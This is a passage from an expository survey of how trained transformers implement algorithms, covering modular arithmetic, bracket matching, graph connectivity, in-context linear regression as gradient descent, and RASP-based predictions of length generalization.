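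In modular multiplication, the algorithm a network appears to use can depend on the method of analysis. Gromov trained networks to multiply correctly but could not find a formula for their weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied designed weights for multiplication and reports that trained networks ended up with similar ones. These solutions seemed to need all frequencies at once, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. The network turns each number into an exponent and adds the exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, $2=3^2$ and $6=3^3$, so $2\cdot6=3^5=5$.

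### Brackets without a stack

In a string of nested brackets of several types, such as ( [ ] { } ), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A conventional program keeps the open brackets in a stack. Yao, Peng and colleagues, in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), constructed a two-layer transformer that finds the matching bracket when the nesting depth is limited. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested by counting opening and closing brackets. The second layer looks up the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After ( [ ], the current depth is 1, so the second layer finds the round bracket, and the only closing bracket allowed next is ).

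Trained networks don't have to work this way, as Wen, Li and colleagues prove in *Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023). If they did, each position in the second layer would attend mostly to the bracket it has to match. The paper studies two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth. The second layer can then spread its attention over the whole string, as long as each opening bracket and its matching closing bracket contribute vectors that cancel. Only the vectors from open brackets remain in the sum, and the feed-forward layer can work out from these which bracket comes next.

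Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including nearly random ones, because the value vectors can compensate for the attention weights. Even with a heavily restricted architecture, the networks Wen and colleagues trained predicted brackets accurately with very different attention patterns, which often looked nothing like a stack. The networks still have to keep track of the open brackets somehow, so an attention map that doesn't look like a stack doesn't show that the network lacks the information a stack would hold.

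### Shortcuts through finite automata

A transformer that simulates a finite automaton step by step, without a scratchpad, needs one layer per input symbol. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues constructed much shallower networks. Each symbol represents a rule that maps every state to the next state. Consecutive rules can be combined into one, and the grouping does not affect the result.

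Suppose three cups stand in the order x, y, z. Rule A swaps the first two and rule B swaps the last two. A followed by B moves the first cup to the end, giving y, z, x. For the sequence A, B, A, B, one layer can combine both pairs at once, and a second layer combines the results to give z, x, y. Each layer doubles the number of symbols that one combined rule covers, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 symbols. For many automata, including the parity machine, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length.

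Liu and colleagues trained transformers on many automata and found that shallow networks, with far fewer layers than input symbols, could learn them. These networks were highly accurate on strings like those in training, but their accuracy dropped on longer strings and on strings with an unusual mix of symbols. The constructed shortcuts are exact for the lengths they cover, so being shallow doesn't by itself make a network unreliable. The trained networks had apparently fitted only the cases that were common in training. With a scratchpad and attention that favours recent tokens, training found the step-by-step solution, which stayed much more accurate on longer and unusual strings.

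Li, Guo and Andreas, in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), looked for such shortcuts in language models that they trained and fine-tuned to track the order of several objects as a sequence of operations rearranges them. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One resembles the construction by Liu and colleagues and combines neighbouring rearrangements in a tree. The other first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which for three objects leaves three of the six possible orders. The model then narrows these down with a tree-like computation.

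Both methods can give the right answer, but models that learned the first one tended to learn faster and generalize better. Li and colleagues could steer which method a model learned for the same final task by first training it on an intermediate task that encouraged or discouraged the even-or-odd step.

### Graph connectivity and the reach of a layer

A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to determine which pairs of nodes are connected. The input is the adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge. It also has 1s on the diagonal, so a path can stay at the same node for a step. An entry of $A^k$ is therefore positive exactly when its two nodes are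 at most $k$ edges apart.

For their proofs they used a simplified transformer without softmax. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it. If $h$ is the stream, with one row per node, and $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, the layer computes

$$\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hWh^\top)\,h.$$

The construction sets $W$ to the identity. The stream starts as $h=[I, A]$, so $hh^\top=I+A^2$, and the first layer appends $\tfrac1n[I+A^2,\ A+A^3]$. One layer therefore reaches nodes three edges away. The second layer multiplies three matrices, each containing powers up to $A^3$, so it reaches nodes nine edges away. With $L$ layers, the network is correct on every graph of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the largest distance between two connected nodes.

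Ye and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative weights do better, because every $L$-layer network with such weights makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$. Networks trained without this restriction hit the same limit. They were reliable up to distance 9 with two layers and 27 with three.

This limit doesn't explain the failures of ordinary two-layer transformers. Ye and colleagues trained them on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks got nearly all new graphs of this kind completely right. But they got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every node joined to all the others in its group. Connected nodes in these graphs are at most 9 steps apart, so a two-layer construction would solve them.

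### How distant pairs teach a shortcut

The trained networks relied partly on degree, the number of edges at a node. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are probably connected. Nodes in the training graphs had about 1.5 neighbours on average, whereas every node in the two fully joined groups has nine. A network that relies on degree will therefore treat the two groups as one connected graph. In the two chains, nearly every node has two neighbours, so a node's degree doesn't indicate which chain the node is in.

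The task does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Ye and colleagues show that, in the simplified transformer, weights with this symmetry split into two parts. One part, which they call the algorithmic channel, combines information only along edges and computes powers of $A$. The other, the heuristic channel, ignores the edges between a given pair and computes totals, such as degrees, over all nodes.

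Which one training strengthens depends on the pairs that the algorithm can't reach. If two nodes are connected but more than $3^L$ edges apart, the algorithmic channel gives them a score of exactly zero, whatever its strength. Only the heuristic channel can raise the score, and the loss rewards this heavily. The loss function used in the proofs turns a score $z$ into the probability $1-e^{-\alpha z}$ that the nodes are connected. For a pair that isn't connected, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\alpha$, which pushes the score down. For a connected pair it is

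$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{1-e^{-\alpha z}}\right).$$

At $\alpha z=0.01$ this is about $-99.5\,\alpha$, so a distant connected pair pushes its score up about 100 times as strongly as an unconnected pair pushes its score down.

If all graphs are within the model's capacity, the algorithmic channel can identify every connected pair by itself. The heuristic channel then mostly adds false connections between separate parts of a graph, so training shrinks it. The proof that it shrinks to zero assumes that the weights are nonnegative and symmetric, and that the push toward zero from disconnected graphs outweighs the opposing push from connected graphs.

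The remedy is to remove training graphs whose diameter is too large for the network. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer simplified network only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, and nearly all of its weight went into the algorithmic channel. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9 could handle the two chains, and it also did better on the two fully joined groups. Including a few graphs above the limit did no harm. The simplified network still classified the chains perfectly as long as roughly 90% of the sum of its squared weights was in the algorithmic channel.

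Training only on easy graphs also fails. One-layer networks trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2 failed on longer chains that they could have represented. This may also explain why adding layers to the ordinary transformers didn't help. By the formula, three layers can handle diameters up to 27, while a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19. All the training graphs were therefore well below the limit, and Ye and colleagues found graphs at the limit to be crucial.

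### Wrong shortcuts and equally correct algorithms

Choosing the training graphs works here because the degree shortcut gives wrong answers on graphs that the algorithm gets right. The same applies to the brittle automaton networks, which fail on strings that were rare in training. But the choice of data can't control whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm, since a network using either can be correct on all $59^2$ pairs. It also can't control whether a network learns a stack-like attention pattern or a nearly random one whose value vectors compensate. In these two cases, other parts of the training setup determine which one the network learns.

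In modular addition, the algorithm that training finds depends on the width of the network, the kind of attention and whether the embedding is trainable. Weight decay matters too, but there it removed memorization, which a test on new pairs would have exposed anyway. The random starting point also matters. Nanda and colleagues saw the same delayed generalization in all five of their runs from different starting points, but Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in initialization can lead to a different algorithm on the same training set. A researcher who takes apart one trained network has therefore identified one of the algorithms that training can reach, and needs more runs to find out how common it is.

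## In-context linear regression: a construction close to what training finds

Training can produce several different algorithms for modular addition. The solutions vary much less when a one-layer network is trained on linear regression from examples in the prompt, and the learned weights match a hand-set construction almost entry by entry.

Each prompt contains $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$, whose label the network has to predict. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and a hidden linear rule, $y=w\cdot x$, produces its label. The coefficients $w$ are different in every prompt. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so it must work out the rule in its activations. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when they pick up a pattern from a few examples. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*,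 trained transformers on such prompts with $d=20$ and Gaussian inputs and coefficients. They compared the networks with least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the examples and is optimal for this task.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

A conventional program could find $w$ by gradient descent. It would start from $w=0$ and lower the squared error on the examples,

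$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2.$$

With learning rate $\eta$, the first step gives $w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

This is a sum of values $y_i$, each multiplied by the dot product of a key $x_i$ and a query $x_q$. An attention head computes exactly this kind of sum if it uses its scores directly instead of passing them through softmax. This is called linear attention, and its scores can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

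Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this observation into weights. Each token holds a complete pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the last token holds $(x_q, 0)$. For a start from $w=0$, the matrices are

$$W_Q=W_K=\begin{bmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_O=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I.$$

The queries and keys come from each token's input, and the values come from its label with the sign reversed. The residual connection adds the attention output to each token's label entry. In the last token, this entry becomes the negative of the prediction, so the network multiplies it by $-1$ at the end.

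Suppose the hidden rule is $w=(3,1)$, the examples are $(1,0)$ with label 3 and $(1,1)$ with label 4, and the new input is $(2,1)$, whose correct label is 7. Let $\eta=1$, so $\eta/N=\frac12$. The new input's dot products with the examples are 2 and 3, and the head returns $\frac12(2\cdot(-3)+3\cdot(-4))=-9$. The prediction after one layer is therefore 9. The table shows the label entries when further layers repeat the same step:

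| Token | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (2, 1), new input | 0 | −9 | −6.25 | −7.125 |

The layer also subtracts from each example's label the part that the current coefficients already explain, so the entry holds the remaining error. The next layer can then take another gradient step with the same matrices, provided that keys and values come only from the examples. The network does not store $w$ explicitly, but the implied coefficients are $(3.5, 2)$ after one layer and $(2.875, 1.375)$ after three.

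### A construction from standard parts

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction of gradient descent, for transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers. Inputs and labels are separate tokens, as they would be in text. The construction uses four basic operations, each taking one layer: copying numbers from one position to another, multiplying two matrices stored in the same residual stream, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant.

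For one example, the network copies $x$ to the position of $y$, computes $w\cdot x$, subtracts $y$ and multiplies the error by $x$. It then writes the old $w$ into the residual stream, adds the term that shrinks large coefficients, computes the new $w$, copies it to the new input and multiplies the two. This construction uses nine operations for a gradient step on a single example, whereas the one by von Oswald and colleagues uses one layer for a step on all the examples together. The residual stream must be wide enough to hold a few vectors of length $d$.

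Their second construction solves the regression directly. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, has the solution $w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Inverting a matrix is awkward for a transformer, but each example adds only one term, $x_ix_i^\top$, to the matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse after such a change:

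$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The network has to carry the whole inverse along, so the width grows with $d^2$.

Both constructions show that transformers can represent regression algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether training would find weights like those in the nine-operation version. They could test whether training finds weights like those in their own construction, because it is only one layer deep.

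### Comparing one trained layer with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples each. The inputs were ten-dimensional, with entries drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and every training step used new prompts with new hidden rules. They then chose the best learning rate for the construction and compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 new prompts.

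The two networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did their sensitivities, which measure how the prediction changes with each entry of the new input. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are the inferred coefficients, so they had fitted nearly the same rule to each prompt.

Doubling the value matrix and halving the query-key product leaves the output unchanged, so von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the trained matrices to the scale used in the construction before comparing the two. After rescaling, the matrices looked the same. A network that averaged the trained and hand-set weights had the same loss as either one.

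The two networks also agreed outside the training conditions. When the inputs came from a wider range, their errors rose quickly and by the same amount, because the learning rate suited only the original range. With slightly weakened updates, both could be applied 50 times in a row, and their losses fell together. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained on a small fixed set of prompts, such as 128, the trained layer did not align with gradient descent.

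The trained layer closely matches gradient descent, but it is still poor at regression. Ten examples without noise determine ten coefficients exactly, so least squares makes no error. For Gaussian inputs, the best single gradient step has $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ times the squared error of always guessing 0, which is 52% when $d=N=10$. The trained layer matches this weak algorithm because one linear layer can't do much better.

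### Proofs that training reaches the solution

Two papers from 2023 prove much of this for Gaussian inputs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimize the average loss of one linear attention layer. The best prediction has the form

$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I,$$

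where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a matrix instead of a single learning rate. If one input feature has four times the variance of another, a plain gradient step exaggerates its coefficient about fourfold, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ largely corrects this. The second term in $\Gamma$ makes the steps smaller when there are few examples.

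If the features are independent with variance 1, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the identity matrix times $1/(1+(d+1)/N)$. The result is von Oswald and colleagues' construction with a particular learning rate, which is 0.48 for ten examples in ten dimensions.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow on the average loss over all possible prompts reaches this minimum. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof requires small starting weights that are already zero wherever the solution is zero, apart from a random block in the query-key product. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether gradient flow also reaches the minimum from other starting points. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, some runs from small random weights made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped.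 Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

The formula also predicts that the trained layer fails when the covariance of the inputs changes, because $\Gamma^{-1}$ is stored in the weights and reflects the inputs seen in training. If all inputs in a new prompt are twice as large as in training, the covariance is four times as large and the prediction is about four times too large. Least squares would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues show that a single linear layer remains fragile even when the covariance varies between training prompts. Larger nonlinear transformers did better, especially when trained on such prompts.

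These results explain the close match. The layer can do little more than multiply $\frac1N\sum y_ix_i$ by a fixed matrix, and the loss has a known optimum. When the input features are independent and identically distributed, no direction is special, so the best matrix is a multiple of the identity. Apart from the rescaling ambiguity, training has to find only one number, the learning rate.

### Several layers and GD++

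With $K$ layers, trained networks usually did better than $K$ steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues describe what they learned as GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j-\gamma\,XX^\top x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the example inputs. This takes two changes to the matrices above. The top-left block of $W_V$ becomes the identity, and that of $W_O$ becomes $-\gamma I$.

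The extra step makes the regression easier. In the two-example prompt, $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, which measure how strongly the examples cover two perpendicular directions. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate for both, so it fits the second direction much more slowly. With $\gamma=0.2$, the step changes an eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, so the eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33 and their ratio falls from 6.9 to 1.8. The step changes the new input in the same way as the examples, so the answer stays the same.

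For a two-layer network whose layers share their weights, tuning $\eta$ and $\gamma$ in the comparison algorithm was enough for nearly perfect agreement. For a five-layer network with separate weights, each layer needed its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$. The predictions and sensitivities then matched, but averaging the trained and constructed weights generally raised the loss. The evidence is weaker beyond one layer because the comparison algorithm has more adjustable numbers and the trained and constructed weights no longer coincide in a simple way.

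The theory also weakens with more layers. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the optimum only after fixing most of the weights at zero and requiring the rest to be symmetric. For more layers, they showed that certain critical points, where the loss has zero slope, correspond to preconditioned gradient descent or to GD++. This doesn't prove that these points are minima or that training reaches them. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure and the loss was close to zero.

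### Is it still gradient descent?

A deep network might instead be using a faster method than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues take this view in the title of their paper *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning*, which is cited in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024). Higher-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Newton's method, for example, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which here is proportional to $XX^\top$, and solves a linear regression in one step.

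GD++ already lies between the two. After $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, the prediction depends on powers of $XX^\top$ up to $K$. In GD++ each layer multiplies three quantities that earlier layers have transformed, so the highest power after $K$ layers is $(3^K-1)/2$. For five layers that is 121 instead of 5. High powers can approximate an inverse much better than low ones, and von Oswald and colleagues compare the input transformation to a truncated series for the inverse of $XX^\top$. Whether to call GD++ "gradient descent" is therefore partly a choice of terminology. The same tripling let the graph networks of Ye and colleagues reach $3^L$ edges with $L$ layers.

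Ordinary transformers behave even less like gradient descent as they get deeper. Akyürek and colleagues trained softmax transformers of different depths on eight-dimensional problems. A single gradient step was the best description of the one-layer network, though not a good one. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When a prompt had fewer than eight examples, many rules fitted them equally well, and the main network, which had 16 layers, used the one with the smallest coefficients, as least squares does by convention. With noisy labels, its predictions matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

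These are the best possible predictions for such data, so any sufficiently good algorithm would produce them. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained small probe networks to read intermediate results from the activations. The probes could read the vector $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, the order that both of their constructions predict. But the probes had to be nonlinear, whereas the constructions store these quantities directly. On eight-dimensional problems, trained networks of width 16 also came close to ridge regression, a smaller width than the $d^2$ of the Sherman–Morrison construction would suggest.

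Even with a single input variable, the number of gradient steps only loosely describes what a network does. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a transformer by hand whose output approximates the result of two gradient steps. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needed four steps to match a trained transformer's average error of 0.000058. The paper argues that the network is too simple to carry out four steps and that it implements a closed-form solution instead. This argument relies on one known way to build gradient steps, so it doesn't rule out a more compact one.

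### Training past a gradient-descent teacher

A network can also take its optimization steps in a scratchpad, where each emitted token holds the current estimate of $w$. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a transformer trained on the steps of gradient descent learns to carry them out this way. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, asked whether it could go on to learn a better method than gradient descent.

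They train one linear attention layer in two stages. In the first, it imitates gradient descent. In the second, it generates its own steps, and the loss compares every step with the true $w$. Cai and Cao prove that it then approximates the Heavy-Ball method, although no training example contains that method. Heavy-Ball adds momentum to gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla L(w_t)+\beta_t(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

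The last term repeats part of the previous step, which speeds up progress in directions with small eigenvalues. With the best $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, Heavy-Ball reaches the smallest average error possible for a method limited to the first $t$ powers of $XX^\top$. The layer's output after $t$ steps has the same limitation, so Heavy-Ball is close to the optimum of the second-stage loss. As with the single layer, a narrow architecture and a loss with a known optimum largely determine what successful training will find.

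The theorem assumes that one block of weights is frozen and that training starts from a special pattern. Ignoring constant factors, it also requires about $10^{12}$ dimensions for a relative error of 0.1, though Cai and Cao note that an error of 0.5 is enough to establish the faster convergence. Their experiments used 12 and 16 dimensions, random starting weights and no frozen blocks, and the trained network still closely matched a well-tuned Heavy-Ball method. Without positional encodings it did no better than gradient descent. Starting directly with the second stage failed because the gradients became infinite or undefined, so in these runs the network had to train with the weaker teacher first to reach the better algorithm.

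Applying a transformer more times before it answers during training can also help when the loss on the training distribution is already zero. In an example in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), training a linear transformer with more of these repetitions pushed it toward a general gradient-descent solver, which worked better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Softmax, separate tokens and language models

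Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether language models learn in context this way. The constructions give reasons to doubt it. The one-layer version needs attention without softmax, an input and its label in the same token, and a residual stream that holds only the regression problem. The trained networks that matched it were trained only on regression prompts.

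Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer because $e^s\approx1+s$ for small scores, and subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the constant 1. The trained heads did this, with unwanted entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign. A gap in performance remained, and layer normalization made the match worse.

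When inputs and labels were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer apparently copied each label to its input, and training took about ten times as long. Training failed with linear attention in both layers, so the first layer had to use softmax. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the theory to multi-layer softmax transformers and to classification, but the data are still synthetic.

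Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. But they expect their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of this learning, and they think gradient descent is one of possibly many methods involved.

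## Which programs predict success on longer inputs

A single linear attention layer learns gradient descent because it can implement few other algorithms. A deeper transformer trained to sort, copy or add could learn many different algorithms, only some of which still work on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers have tried to predict from the task alone whether training will find one that does, mostly by using RASP-like programming languages. If a program in a suitable language solves the task at every length, training should find a transformer that behaves like the program.

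### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained until it fits its data will probably handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at all lengths. The method must be simple enough to write in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The training data must be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture rests on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones.

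Ordinary RASP is too permissive to predict success on longer inputs. Its programs can apply arbitrarily complicated functions to a single entry and do arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. Positional encodings that support halving for 20 positions have no natural extension to 50. In RASP-L, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. All values other than positions are 8-bit integers, so a function of one value is a table with 256 entries. A program may compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it can't add positions or turn them into ordinary numbers. Similar limits apply to the counts from `selector_width`, because a program could otherwise recover its position by counting all earlier positions. RASP-L also adds heads that return the largest or smallest selected value instead of the average.

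The researchers tested four tasks with short RASP-L programs and three for which they could not write one. They used learned positional encodings, put several independent problems in each context and ran 20 random seeds per setting.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent token | yes | trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
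| Copy a string of distinct tokens | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort distinct numbers | yes | trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two symbols | none found | fails |
| Add two numbers | none found | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | none found | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |

The sorting program is a single line that applies the same rule as the paper sorter. To copy distinct tokens, the network finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. That doesn't work for a string like ababa, where every token has several earlier occurrences. The network would have to calculate which position to read from, which RASP-L doesn't allow.

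Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the counting networks behaved like the program on inputs that never occur in training. When they replaced the count with random tokens, the networks still almost always output the previous token plus one. Networks trained on short sequences were less reliable at stopping at the right point, which probably explains their errors on longer ones.

Another experiment tested whether transformers prefer short programs. The task was to report whether 20 bits were all 1. In training, a 0 could appear only among the first 15 bits, so a network could ignore the last five and still be right. The program that looks for a 0 anywhere is a single line in RASP-L, and ignoring five bits would make it longer. A rival theory, in which transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, predicts that the network will ignore the last five bits. The trained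 transformer got every test string right, including those with a 0 among the last five bits.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, report an apparent counterexample. Short RASP programs can copy a string of a's and b's, swap the two letters or reverse the string, but small encoder-decoder transformers trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters failed as soon as the strings got longer. When copying or swapping, they usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped too early.

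I don't think this refutes the conjecture, because the training lengths covered a narrow range, and the counting networks also failed to generalize when all their training sequences had the same length. The RASP program for copying also sends each letter to the same position in the output, whereas a network that writes one token at a time has to keep track of its place in a string full of repeats. No RASP-L program is known for that version of copying.

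### Counting programs and C-RASP

Zhou and colleagues found no RASP-L program for parity, but their definition of the language was too loose to prove that none exists. One of their listings, for example, compares the results of two different `selector_width` calls, which their rules forbid. Huang, Yang and colleagues closed this gap in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) by using the counting language C-RASP.

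Every C-RASP variable is either a truth value or a count at each position. A program starts from tests such as "the token here is a 1". It can combine truth values with "and" and "not", add and subtract counts, choose between two counts, and compare them. Its one operation across positions counts how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition. Majority, in the version where ties count as a yes, takes three lines:

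```
ones(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i with a 1
zeros(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with a 0
M(i)     = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)
```

The value of the last line at the last position is the answer. On 01101 the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M | no | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

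The program compiles to averaging heads and a threshold unit, and the same weights work at every length.

The extended version of C-RASP lets a program test a position for properties such as being even, and count over positions at a fixed distance, such as the previous one. Plain C-RASP corresponds to transformers without positional encodings, and the extended version to transformers with learned ones.

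Because the programming language has an exact definition, Huang and colleagues could prove that no program exists for some tasks. There is none for parity, even in the extended version, or for recognizing strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. A two-state machine can recognize those strings, but a fixed set of counts isn't enough to determine whether a or b came most recently.

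### What the idealized learner minimizes

To connect programs with learning, Huang and colleagues define a learner that picks a new transformer for each context length $n$. The transformer must match the target function on every input of length up to $n/2$. Among all transformers that do, the learner picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible value. The complexity adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the largest rank of the value matrices and the sizes of the weights, embeddings and biases. It also includes

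$$\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|p_1^\top K_{l,h}^\top Q_{l,h}\,p_j\big|^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the positional encoding of position $j$, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head $h$ in layer $l$. This term penalizes attention that depends on position alone. Without it, a head could attend to some distant position by accident, and short training inputs would never expose the mistake. The width of the network is free.

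If an extended C-RASP program computes the target function, then beyond some length, every transformer the learner picks is correct on its whole context, which is twice as long as the inputs it has seen. The proof relies on bounded complexity, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm eventually makes a mistake on an input short enough for the learner to see, so in the end only correct ones remain.

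Unlike this idealized learner, gradient descent may stop far from the simplest solution. It also sees only a sample of the inputs, while the learner with a context of 100 tokens sees all of the more than $10^{15}$ bit strings of length up to 50. The learner's transformers must use positional encodings only through relative distances, which ordinary training doesn't require. Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialization keeps the positional term small in wide networks, so the penalty reflects a tendency of training. They leave open the rest of the gap between the learner and gradient descent, including how long the training inputs must be.

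The theorem has a partial converse. If no transformer of bounded complexity computes the function at all lengths, generalization fails once the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs, although it may still succeed at twice the training length. Copying arbitrary strings and adding $n$-digit numbers are two such functions. In the networks that the theorem covers, the first half of an input of length $2N$ can pass only about $C\log N$ bits to the second half, where $C$ is fixed, but copying a random string of $N$ bits requires passing all $N$.

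The predictions largely matched the results of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. They found extended C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Of the 17 languages, transformers generalized only on those 13. However, the researchers chose the training settings by their performance on lengths up to 100, so the results show what training can achieve with well-chosen settings.

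The guarantee assumes a fixed alphabet, so a string of distinct tokens can be no longer than the alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a variant, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for idealized learners whose training inputs grow in length, vocabulary or both.

### How many examples a program implies

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, use C-RASP programs to bound the number of training examples. Their learner guesses. It draws all the weights at random from a finite set of $Q$ values, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. If a narrow transformer implements the program, a wider one can contain it, provided that certain weights keep the narrow network's values or are zero. The fewer weights this fixes, the more often a random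 guess lands on a correct network. The number fixed is a known quantity $M$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's error is below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(M\log Q+3\log\frac2\delta\Big).$$

$M$ grows with the number of layers times the width, whereas a bound based on counting all the weights would grow with the square of the width.

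Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the example of a program that checks nested brackets of one type, with seven operations and nine variables. For a network with seven layers, width 64 and 256 possible values per weight, $M$ is at least about 43,500. An error of 10% then requires about 2.4 million examples. A training set of that size is feasible, but the learner is impractical because the proof guarantees each guess a success probability of only about $256^{-43{,}500}$. The bound also applies only to new strings from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover longer inputs. They call their bounds preliminary.

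### Seven theories on one set of tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories on 19 tasks. They used each theory's criterion to predict whether each task would be "easy" or "hard", and supplied missing proofs themselves.

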